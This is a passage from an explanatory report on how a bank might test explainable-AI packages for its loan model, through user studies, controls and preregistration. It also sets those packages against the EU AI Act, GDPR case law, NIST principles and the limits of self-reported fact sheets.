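If an explanation relies on lending terms, the team needs participants who are loan officers or have similar knowledge. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 18 studies because their participants were unsuitable, for example because they lacked relevant knowledge. Participants' knowledge of AI also matters. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024), a survey written in 2022, describes evidence that AI novices gain less from explanations than experts do and are more likely to feel satisfied without good reason. The 300 people should therefore resemble the bank's officers in their knowledge of both lending and AI, or the team should treat the study as a test of general comprehension.

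The team should also expect to exclude some participants. *CoAX* used a comprehension check to exclude 165 people (33%) and kept 335. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* recruited 352 people for its four main conditions and excluded 107 (30%). At those rates, the bank would have to recruit about 430 to 450 people to keep 300. If it excludes people who fail a comprehension check, the results will apply only to those who pass. The bank can't replace its own officers so easily, so it should give them more training instead of excluding them.

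When experts are scarce, each can use several packages. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, by Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, reviewed 42 studies with medical professionals and found that most had ten participants or fewer, and most showed every condition to every participant. Showing everyone every condition requires fewer people because each person is compared with themselves. Suppose the bank wants 80% power to detect a 10-point difference between two packages with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the standard deviation is again 0.20. With separate groups, it would need 128 officers in total. If each officer used both packages and their two scores had a correlation of 0.5, it would need 34.

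The saving is only worthwhile if what officers learn from one package doesn't affect how they use the next. An officer who discovers from SHAP that the model penalises a third loan will still know this when she switches to LIME. Varying the order spreads this effect across the packages but doesn't remove it. If the completeness results show that the explanations reveal general rules about the model, a separate group of officers for each package is safer. If each explanation concerns only the applicant on the screen, officers can probably use several packages, with different applications for each.

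### What to teach before the test

People readily draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports an experiment with 316 people in which a model scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw SHAP attributions, and others saw individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how one applicant's score changes as one feature varies. Each person then answered ten questions, and the correct answer to six was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who had received only a short note about the explanation recognised 28.7% of these unanswerable questions with SHAP and 16.4% with ICE.

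Many of the mistakes were reasonable guesses. In interviews before the experiment, all nine participants tried to judge a feature's importance from the shape or steepness of its ICE curve. Four used the size and sign of a SHAP attribution to predict what would happen if the feature changed. Adding the right kind of explanation often didn't help, because participants used it to confirm what they already believed.

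Other participants in the experiment practised with a chatbot that pointed out when an explanation couldn't answer their question. In a later test without the chatbot, they recognised 49.7% of the unanswerable questions with SHAP and 34.3% with ICE. When the chatbot had also provided an explanation that could answer the question, the figures rose to 65.7% and 60.6%. These participants' accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 67.6% to 80.4% with SHAP, so they weren't simply choosing "cannot tell" more often. But they spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10, so some of the improvement may have come from extra practice.

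The bank's team can turn the assumptions and limits on its fact sheet into similar training. For SHAP, the team might tell officers that "−8" comes from comparing this applicant with an average one and doesn't show what would happen if she repaid a loan. It could then test this point in the comprehension check and include "cannot tell" as an answer. Listing every technical assumption would probably overwhelm officers, and Xuan and colleagues recommend explaining only the limits that bear on a person's question.

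Participants may need this training most when explanations are clear. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people were more likely to read unsupported information into explanations that were very easy to understand. Counterfactuals were harder to understand but less likely to mislead.

Including a few of the model's mistakes in the practice cases also seems sensible, as long as every group sees the same ones. Jalali and colleagues asked people to predict both the true price class of a flat and the model's mistaken prediction. After people had studied explanations of other mistakes and borderline cases, the number who got both right rose from 4 to 15 of the 24 LIME users and from 7 to 12 of the 22 SHAP users. They answered the same questions both times, so repetition may explain some of the gain.

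The study should give participants only as much training as the bank will later give its officers. An hour of coaching might make every package look useful, but the result would mean little if new staff got only a one-page guide.

### Which controls to add

Without a control group, the bank could learn that officers did better with SHAP than with LIME but not whether either helped. Of the 42 medical studies that Babakov and colleagues reviewed, 16 tested an explainer without comparing it with anything. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) has a better design for the bank to follow. Its participants judged loan requests with no AI, with AI advice alone, or with AI advice and one of four kinds of explanation. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the advice, and comparing advice with and without an explanation shows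 what the explanation adds.

An uninformative explanation, such as a random one, is another useful control. Sokol and Flach cite evidence that presenting an explanation can make people more inclined to believe it. A chart might also slow officers down and make them read the application more carefully. If officers do equally well with real and random explanations, the information in the real ones isn't what helped them.

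Colin and colleagues included this control, using heatmaps that marked visually noticeable areas without using the model. In the last session of the husky task, people who studied these heatmaps scored 61.4%, slightly worse than those who saw none. Seeing a heatmap therefore didn't by itself explain the benefit of Grad-CAM.

The bank could make a random explanation by showing another applicant's attributions from the same package, which would keep the format and length the same. Officers would notice the swap if the chart listed open loans as a reason for refusing someone who had none, so the team should swap explanations only between applicants with broadly similar records. Similar applicants may have been refused for similar reasons, though, so the team should also run its faithfulness test on the swapped explanations and discard any that happen to be accurate.

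Each added control group reduces the number of participants in the others. Adding a no-explanation group to the three explainers leaves 75 people in each group and six pairs to compare, which raises the smallest detectable difference from about 9 points to 11. Adding a random-explanation group as well would raise it to about 13 points. With all six explainers and only the no-explanation control, it would be about 17. With only 300 people, the team might do better to test two packages against both controls, which also gives four groups of 75.

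### What to predict in advance

Property results are most useful for prediction if the team writes down its predictions before seeing any data. Researchers can preregister a study by publishing a dated record of their hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis. Baer and colleagues did this, but none of the 42 medical studies did, and 29 of them didn't test for statistical significance. Without such a record, a team with four packages and several outcomes could easily find a favourable comparison afterwards and present it as the one it had planned.

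The bank should record its screening rules as well as its predictions. For example, it might write that the team will drop any package that fails the label-shuffling test, that decision accuracy is the main outcome, and that it expects officers to do better with SHAP than with LIME because SHAP was more faithful on individual applications. The bank should also record what it will do if no package beats the no-explanation group by a worthwhile amount.

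The team can make more specific predictions if it records every property score for every explanation it shows, as Liedeker and colleagues did. The bank could predict that SHAP would help on applications where its explanations are accurate, and have little effect or even do harm on the others. Testing this prediction is better than comparing two packages because the format and length of the explanations stay the same.

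Accurately explained applications may also be easier to judge without help, which is another reason for the no-explanation group. These are invented results for one package:

| Applications | Correct with the package | Correct without explanations | Effect of the package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately explained | 80% | 72% | +8 points |
| Inaccurately explained | 55% | 60% | −5 points |

Among officers who used the package, accurate explanations seem to make a difference of 25 points. The control group shows that 12 of those points come from the applications themselves, leaving 13 that could be due to accuracy.

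*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that testing whether an effect differs between groups of cases takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect. The bank might need fewer because every officer would judge both kinds of application, but it should probably still treat this prediction as secondary.

The analysis also has to allow for repeated answers. If 300 people judge 20 applications each, the 6,000 answers are not independent, because some people are better judges and some applications are easier. Treating the answers as independent would make the results look more certain than they are. Xuan and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between applications.

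### Where officers have to come first

The bank cannot use property scores to decide how to word an explanation or lay out the screen, or to predict whether officers will trust it. Jalali and colleagues found several problems of this kind by interviewing their participants. The scale of SHAP's charts changed from one flat to another, so people took a long bar for a large contribution even when the contribution was tiny. LIME sometimes gave different ranges for the same feature in two flats of the same class, which confused people even though the software was working as designed. A pilot with a few officers could reveal problems like these.

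Pilots can also show that participants are ignoring the explanation. In theirs, Jalali and colleagues found that people relied on what they already thought about features such as the crime rate, so they renamed the features F1 to F5. The bank could do the same if it only wanted to know whether officers could read the charts, but this wouldn't suit a study of lending decisions, because officers are supposed to use what they know about income and debt.

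Questions about trust are harder to answer with a pilot, and ratings can be misleading. In the experiment by Xuan and colleagues, people who learned the limits of SHAP attributions from the simpler chatbot understood the attributions better than people who got only a note, but rated them as less detailed. If the bank chose a package by such ratings, it might reject the one that disclosed the most about its limits. The bank should measure trust by whether officers follow good recommendations and overrule bad ones, and use ratings to learn what officers find annoying or confusing.

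The team should do some of this work before measuring any properties. Ma recommends finding out what users need before designing an explanation. Five officers might say they already know which applicants are risky and mainly want to know when the model has seen few similar cases. The team would then need explainers that report uncertainty, and careful measurements of SHAP's faithfulness wouldn't help much.

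The team should work with officers again after the property tests, once it has real explanations to show them. Babakov and colleagues recommend a small pilot in which participants think aloud or give an interview afterwards. They advise against using the same experts in the main study, because earlier involvement could bias them in favour of the system. A bank with few officers may struggle to find enough for both studies, so it could ask recently retired officers or staff from another lender to join the pilot.

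## Checking an explainer against accepted good practice

A bank may have to convince a regulator that its explainer is acceptable, even if it never runs a user study. Results from testing the explainer's properties can help, but the bank first has to know which norms to compare them with. Possible norms come from law, standards bodies and researchers, and most are newer than the 2020 proposal for fact sheets.

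### What compliance meant in 2020

Sokol and Flach wanted developers to use the fact sheet as a checklist while building an explainer. They point out that even experienced practitioners make obvious mistakes when work is stressful or repetitive, and that checklists prevent most of these. Surgical teams, for example, use one to account for their tools after an operation. The finished sheet would also serve as a report for regulators and certification bodies. Since every sheet has the same headings, an official could compare two explainers heading by heading.

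Unlike a nurse's count of surgical tools, many entries on a fact sheet have no right answer. Sokol and Flach accept this but think a reasoned discussion of those entries is still worthwhile.

They deliberately avoided calling the sheet a standard, a guideline or a recommendation. They worried that calling it a standard could put people off using it, because enforced standards may slow research. They also had no power to enforce one, so they left that to bodies such as the engineering association IEEE. As a result, the sheet has no pass mark. A very unstable explainer can have an excellent fact sheet, provided the sheet reports the instability. To show compliance, the bank needs both a completed sheet and a norm from another source.

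### The EU's AI Act

If the bank lends to people in the European Union, the most detailed norm is the AI Act of 2024. Its strictest duties, short of outright bans, apply to high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it, and a bank that built its own loan model is both.

Three articles matter most here. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware that they may rely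 on it too much. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

None of these articles mentions LIME, SHAP or any other method. *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček et al., 2025) notes that lawyers and researchers dispute whether the Act requires explainability methods at all. Article 13 requires the provider to report the loan model's accuracy, but doesn't explicitly require the same for its explanations. A provider might therefore try to comply by providing a good accuracy figure and an unfaithful bar chart. That would be hard to defend under Article 14, because officers can't interpret a score correctly if the reasons beside it are false.

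Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not apply yet. In July 2026, less than a month before they were due to take effect, the European Parliament and Council postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the other uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards meant to help providers comply were late.

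It is less clear whether Article 86, the right to an explanation, already applies. The postponement doesn't cover it, and the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte (2026) points out in *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 still stands, so the right seems to be in force. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. The amended Act also exempts operators of most high-risk systems already in service when those rules take effect, unless the design later changes significantly. On a strict reading, an applicant might have no claim under Article 86 until the bank redesigns its model. A bank choosing an explainer now should probably assume that applicants will have the right during the software's lifetime.

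### "Meaningful information" in court

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because a credit agency's automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. The agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received showed very good credit standing, although the agency had actually rated her as not creditworthy.

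An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice said the agency has to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

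The words "actually applied" come close to making faithfulness a legal requirement. "We gave your data equal weight" is short, stable and easy to understand, so it would do well on several properties that researchers measure. But if the Austrian court was right about the facts, that explanation described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not apply where the bank's officers make the final decision. But in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. A bank whose officers almost always follow the model would be unwise to assume it is exempt.

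### Norms from standards bodies and researchers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary norms in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A system should give reasons for its outputs (explanation), and the intended recipients should be able to understand them (meaningful). The reasons should correctly reflect how the system produced the output (explanation accuracy). The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it is confident enough in its output (knowledge limits).

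ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers similar topics. It describes approaches that can serve people's different reasons for wanting an explanation, so it is more useful for choosing an explainer than for passing or failing one.

Moshkovitz and colleagues offer a checklist for research papers, which they hope will make the field pay more attention to people and what they do with explanations. They want researchers to define what an explanation is for, rigorously test each property they claim, evaluate whether the explanation helps with a specific task, and say what action it makes possible. The bank could ask a supplier to do the same.

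Krutský and colleagues reduce 17 properties from earlier work to six: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness, verifiability (whether someone can compare the explanation with expert knowledge), actionability and scalability. They link these to the AI Act's high-risk uses and to the people who need the explanation. They consider faithfulness important for everyone. For decisions about loans and other resources, they add verifiability and actionability, and say that a person who wants to change a decision also needs an intuitive explanation. These links are the researchers' own judgement, and a regulator may disagree.

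### What can settle each requirement

The team can split most of these norms into parts it can settle by reading and reasoning, parts it has to measure, and parts it has to test with people.

| Norm | Analysis | Measurement | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13: instructions for deployers | Do they cover the limits and any means of explaining outputs? | Are the stated figures correct? | Can officers understand them? |
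| Article 14: human oversight | Does the screen show the limits? | Do the explanations match the model? | Do officers interpret the score correctly and avoid over-relying on it? |
| Article 86: right to explanation | What role does the score play in the decision? | Did the elements named affect the score? | Is the explanation clear and meaningful to the applicant? |
| GDPR, as read by the Court of Justice | Which personal data does the model use? | Would the stated changes alter the result? | Can the applicant use the explanation to contest the decision? |
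| NIST: explanation | Does the system give reasons? | – | – |
| NIST: meaningful | – | – | Do the intended recipients understand the reasons? |
| NIST: explanation accuracy | – | Do the reasons reflect how the model works? | – |
| NIST: knowledge limits | What cases was the model designed for? | Does it flag unfamiliar or uncertain cases? | – |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Has the supplier defined the purpose? | Does each claimed property pass its test? | Does the explanation help with the task? |

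The team can check most of the first two columns before any officer or applicant takes part. To test knowledge limits, the team could give the system 200 records unlike any in the archive, such as those of applicants with ten times the usual income, and count how many the system flags. Explanation accuracy is harder to check because faithfulness metrics can disagree, but the team can still find serious failures.

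The team can't settle the last column in the same way, because whether an explanation is "clear", "intelligible" or "meaningful" depends partly on who reads it. The team can remove obvious obstacles by cutting jargon or shortening a list of 40 features, and that may be enough to show that it tried. But it needs evidence from applicants to know whether they understand the result.

This limits what a supplier can honestly claim. A package by itself could produce explanations that match a given model on 98% of cases in a given test, but whether those explanations comply with Article 86 depends on who receives them and how the bank makes its decisions, which the supplier may not know.

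### From a legal phrase to a test

Suppose the bank wants to send refused applicants the kind of explanation the Court of Justice suggested, which describes how different personal data would have changed the result. The closest property to check is the validity of a counterfactual explanation. If the explanation is that the model would have recommended approval with two open loans instead of three, the team can change the number of loans in the record and rerun the model. It can do this for every letter before sending it, so it doesn't need to tolerate any invalid explanations.

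This test would miss two problems. The bank's officers make the final decision, so the letter should say that the model's recommendation would have changed, not that the applicant would have got the loan. The Court also wants people to understand which of their data the company used. A letter that mentions only open loans would not tell the applicant that the model also used her postcode, so the bank should also list the data.

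The letter also has to be concise, so the natural property to check is sparsity. The team can measure how limiting the number of changed features affects past refusals. Suppose it gets these results.

| Most features a letter may change | Refusals with a valid explanation | Left without one, per 10,000 refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4,000 |
| 2 | 85% | 1,500 |
| 3 | 95% | 500 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 |

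The Court did not specify how many changes are concise enough, and neither the AI Act nor NIST's principles give a number. A limit of two would make most letters easy to read, but 1,500 people would need another kind of explanation. A limit of six would give everyone a valid explanation, but some people would have to work through six simultaneous changes. The bank might choose three and write individual letters to the 500 people still without a valid explanation. That would be reasonable, but the measurements don't show that it is the right choice. The team should record the limit and its reasons on the fact sheet so that a regulator can challenge them.

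A user study then has to establish whether people can use the letter. According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. The team could show participants an applicant's file and refusal letter, and plant an error in some of the files, such as listing a loan the applicant repaid last year as still owed. It would measure how many participants notice the error and understand that it could have changed the result, and compare those who got a letter with the counterfactual to those who got one without it.

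There is also no norm for how intelligible such a letter must be. If 70% of people catch the error with the new letter and 55% without it, the letter helps, but three in ten people still miss good grounds for a complaint. Technical standards may eventually supply some of these thresholds, but a committee would have to make the same kind of judgement to set them.

### When the norms disagree

Article 13 requires instructions to be both concise and complete, and the Austrian expert and the Court of Justice differed over the same trade-off. The expert's list would have let CK check the calculation, but many people would have struggled to follow it. The Court's version is easier to read, but it makes the calculation harder to check.

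Actionability can conflict with the right to contest a decision. A refused applicant cannot change her age, but if the model would have recommended approval for an otherwise identical applicant ten years younger, she may have grounds to complain of discrimination. A package that suggests only changes she can make would not show her this. The Court referred to variations in the personal data that the company took into account, and did not limit them to data that a person can change.

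Research lists can also leave out properties that matter legally. Krutský and colleagues dropped counterability, which is whether people have a process for objecting, because it belongs to the whole system and not to the explainer. That division is sensible, but a bank that checked only their six properties could still lack a complaints procedure.

Another conflict is that vague directions keep the bank's thresholds secret but tell the applicant less. The Court has ruled that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant should see.

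The bank can avoid some of these conflicts by writing separate documents for the regulator and the applicant. Sokol and Flach expect an explainer used for certification to reveal more than an explainer used for customers. The regulator could get the thresholds, the full list of features and all the test results, while the applicant gets a short letter. Both documents must still describe the same calculation.

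### The trouble with self-reporting

Sokol and Flach think the researchers who design an explainer and the engineers who implement it are the best people to write its fact sheet. These researchers and engineers know the software, but they also have the most to gain from a flattering account. Even if they don't intend to mislead, they may not think to test their own assumptions.

Legal compliance doesn't always require an outside assessment either. The AI Act requires a notified body to assess some high-risk systems. Under the Act, as marked up by Osborne Clarke (2026), that body must be independent of the provider, and its assessors can't help to design, market or use high-risk systems. But providers of credit-scoring systems generally assess their own compliance, so a regulator may see only the bank's own account until something goes wrong.

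The Austrian expert's list of scores suggests how an outsider could check such an explanation without seeing the formula. If two people have the same data on every factor the explanation mentions, but the model gives them different scores, the explanation must have left something out. The bank could give an auditor a sample of anonymised records, scores and explanations to check.

A self-reported score can also be true but misleading. Suppose a package is no better than random attributions, and each test has a 5% chance of making it look better. A supplier that runs ten independent tests has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one good result to report. Real metrics overlap, so the chance would usually be lower, but a supplier can get more chances by varying the baseline, the dataset and the number of features deleted. The bank should ask for a list of every test the supplier ran,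 and repeat the most important ones on its own model.

Sheets also go out of date. If the bank retrains its loan model in June, a faithfulness score from January applies only to the old model. Norms change too. A sheet written in spring 2026 would have given August 2026 as the starting date for Article 13, but that date has since changed. Sokol and Flach propose keeping the sheets in an online repository, where other people could correct them and reviewers could check the changes. This would help keep the general description of a method current, but only the bank can update the results for its own model.

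Article 27 of the AI Act has a better rule for a related document. Lenders that use high-risk credit-scoring systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use, and update the assessment if they find it is out of date. The bank could treat its fact sheet the same way and run a new test after every retraining, every update to the package and every change in what officers see.

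### How many people use fact sheets

Sokol and Flach planned to write sheets for popular methods, starting with LIME and then a well-known method for counterfactual explanations, and to publish them on a website where others could add their own. There seems to be no published count of how many explainers now have a sheet. The 2020 paper's citation count wouldn't measure this, since researchers can easily cite a template without filling it in.

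The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues provides some indirect evidence about demand. Only three of the 34 respondents (8.8%) named compliance with regulations as a goal of their explanations, while 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, 58.8% named increasing trust, and 52.9% named finding faults in models. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 95% interval for the compliance figure would run from about 2% to 24%. They also included researchers, who may have no regulator to satisfy, so the figure for banks could be much higher.

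Other answers suggest that people lack the information a good sheet would contain. The respondents had used 16 feature attribution techniques, and 26.5% named unclear parameter choices as a problem. People therefore seem to need documentation for more than compliance, though the demand for compliance may also grow as December 2027 approaches.

A bank can write a sheet itself instead of waiting for its suppliers. Sokol and Flach point out that anyone familiar with a method or its software can write one afterwards, whereas documenting a dataset requires knowing how it was collected. If the bank's team has tested four packages for a user study, it will already have most of the material. In its next contract, the bank could also require the supplier to complete a blank sheet, then compare the supplier's answers with its own.
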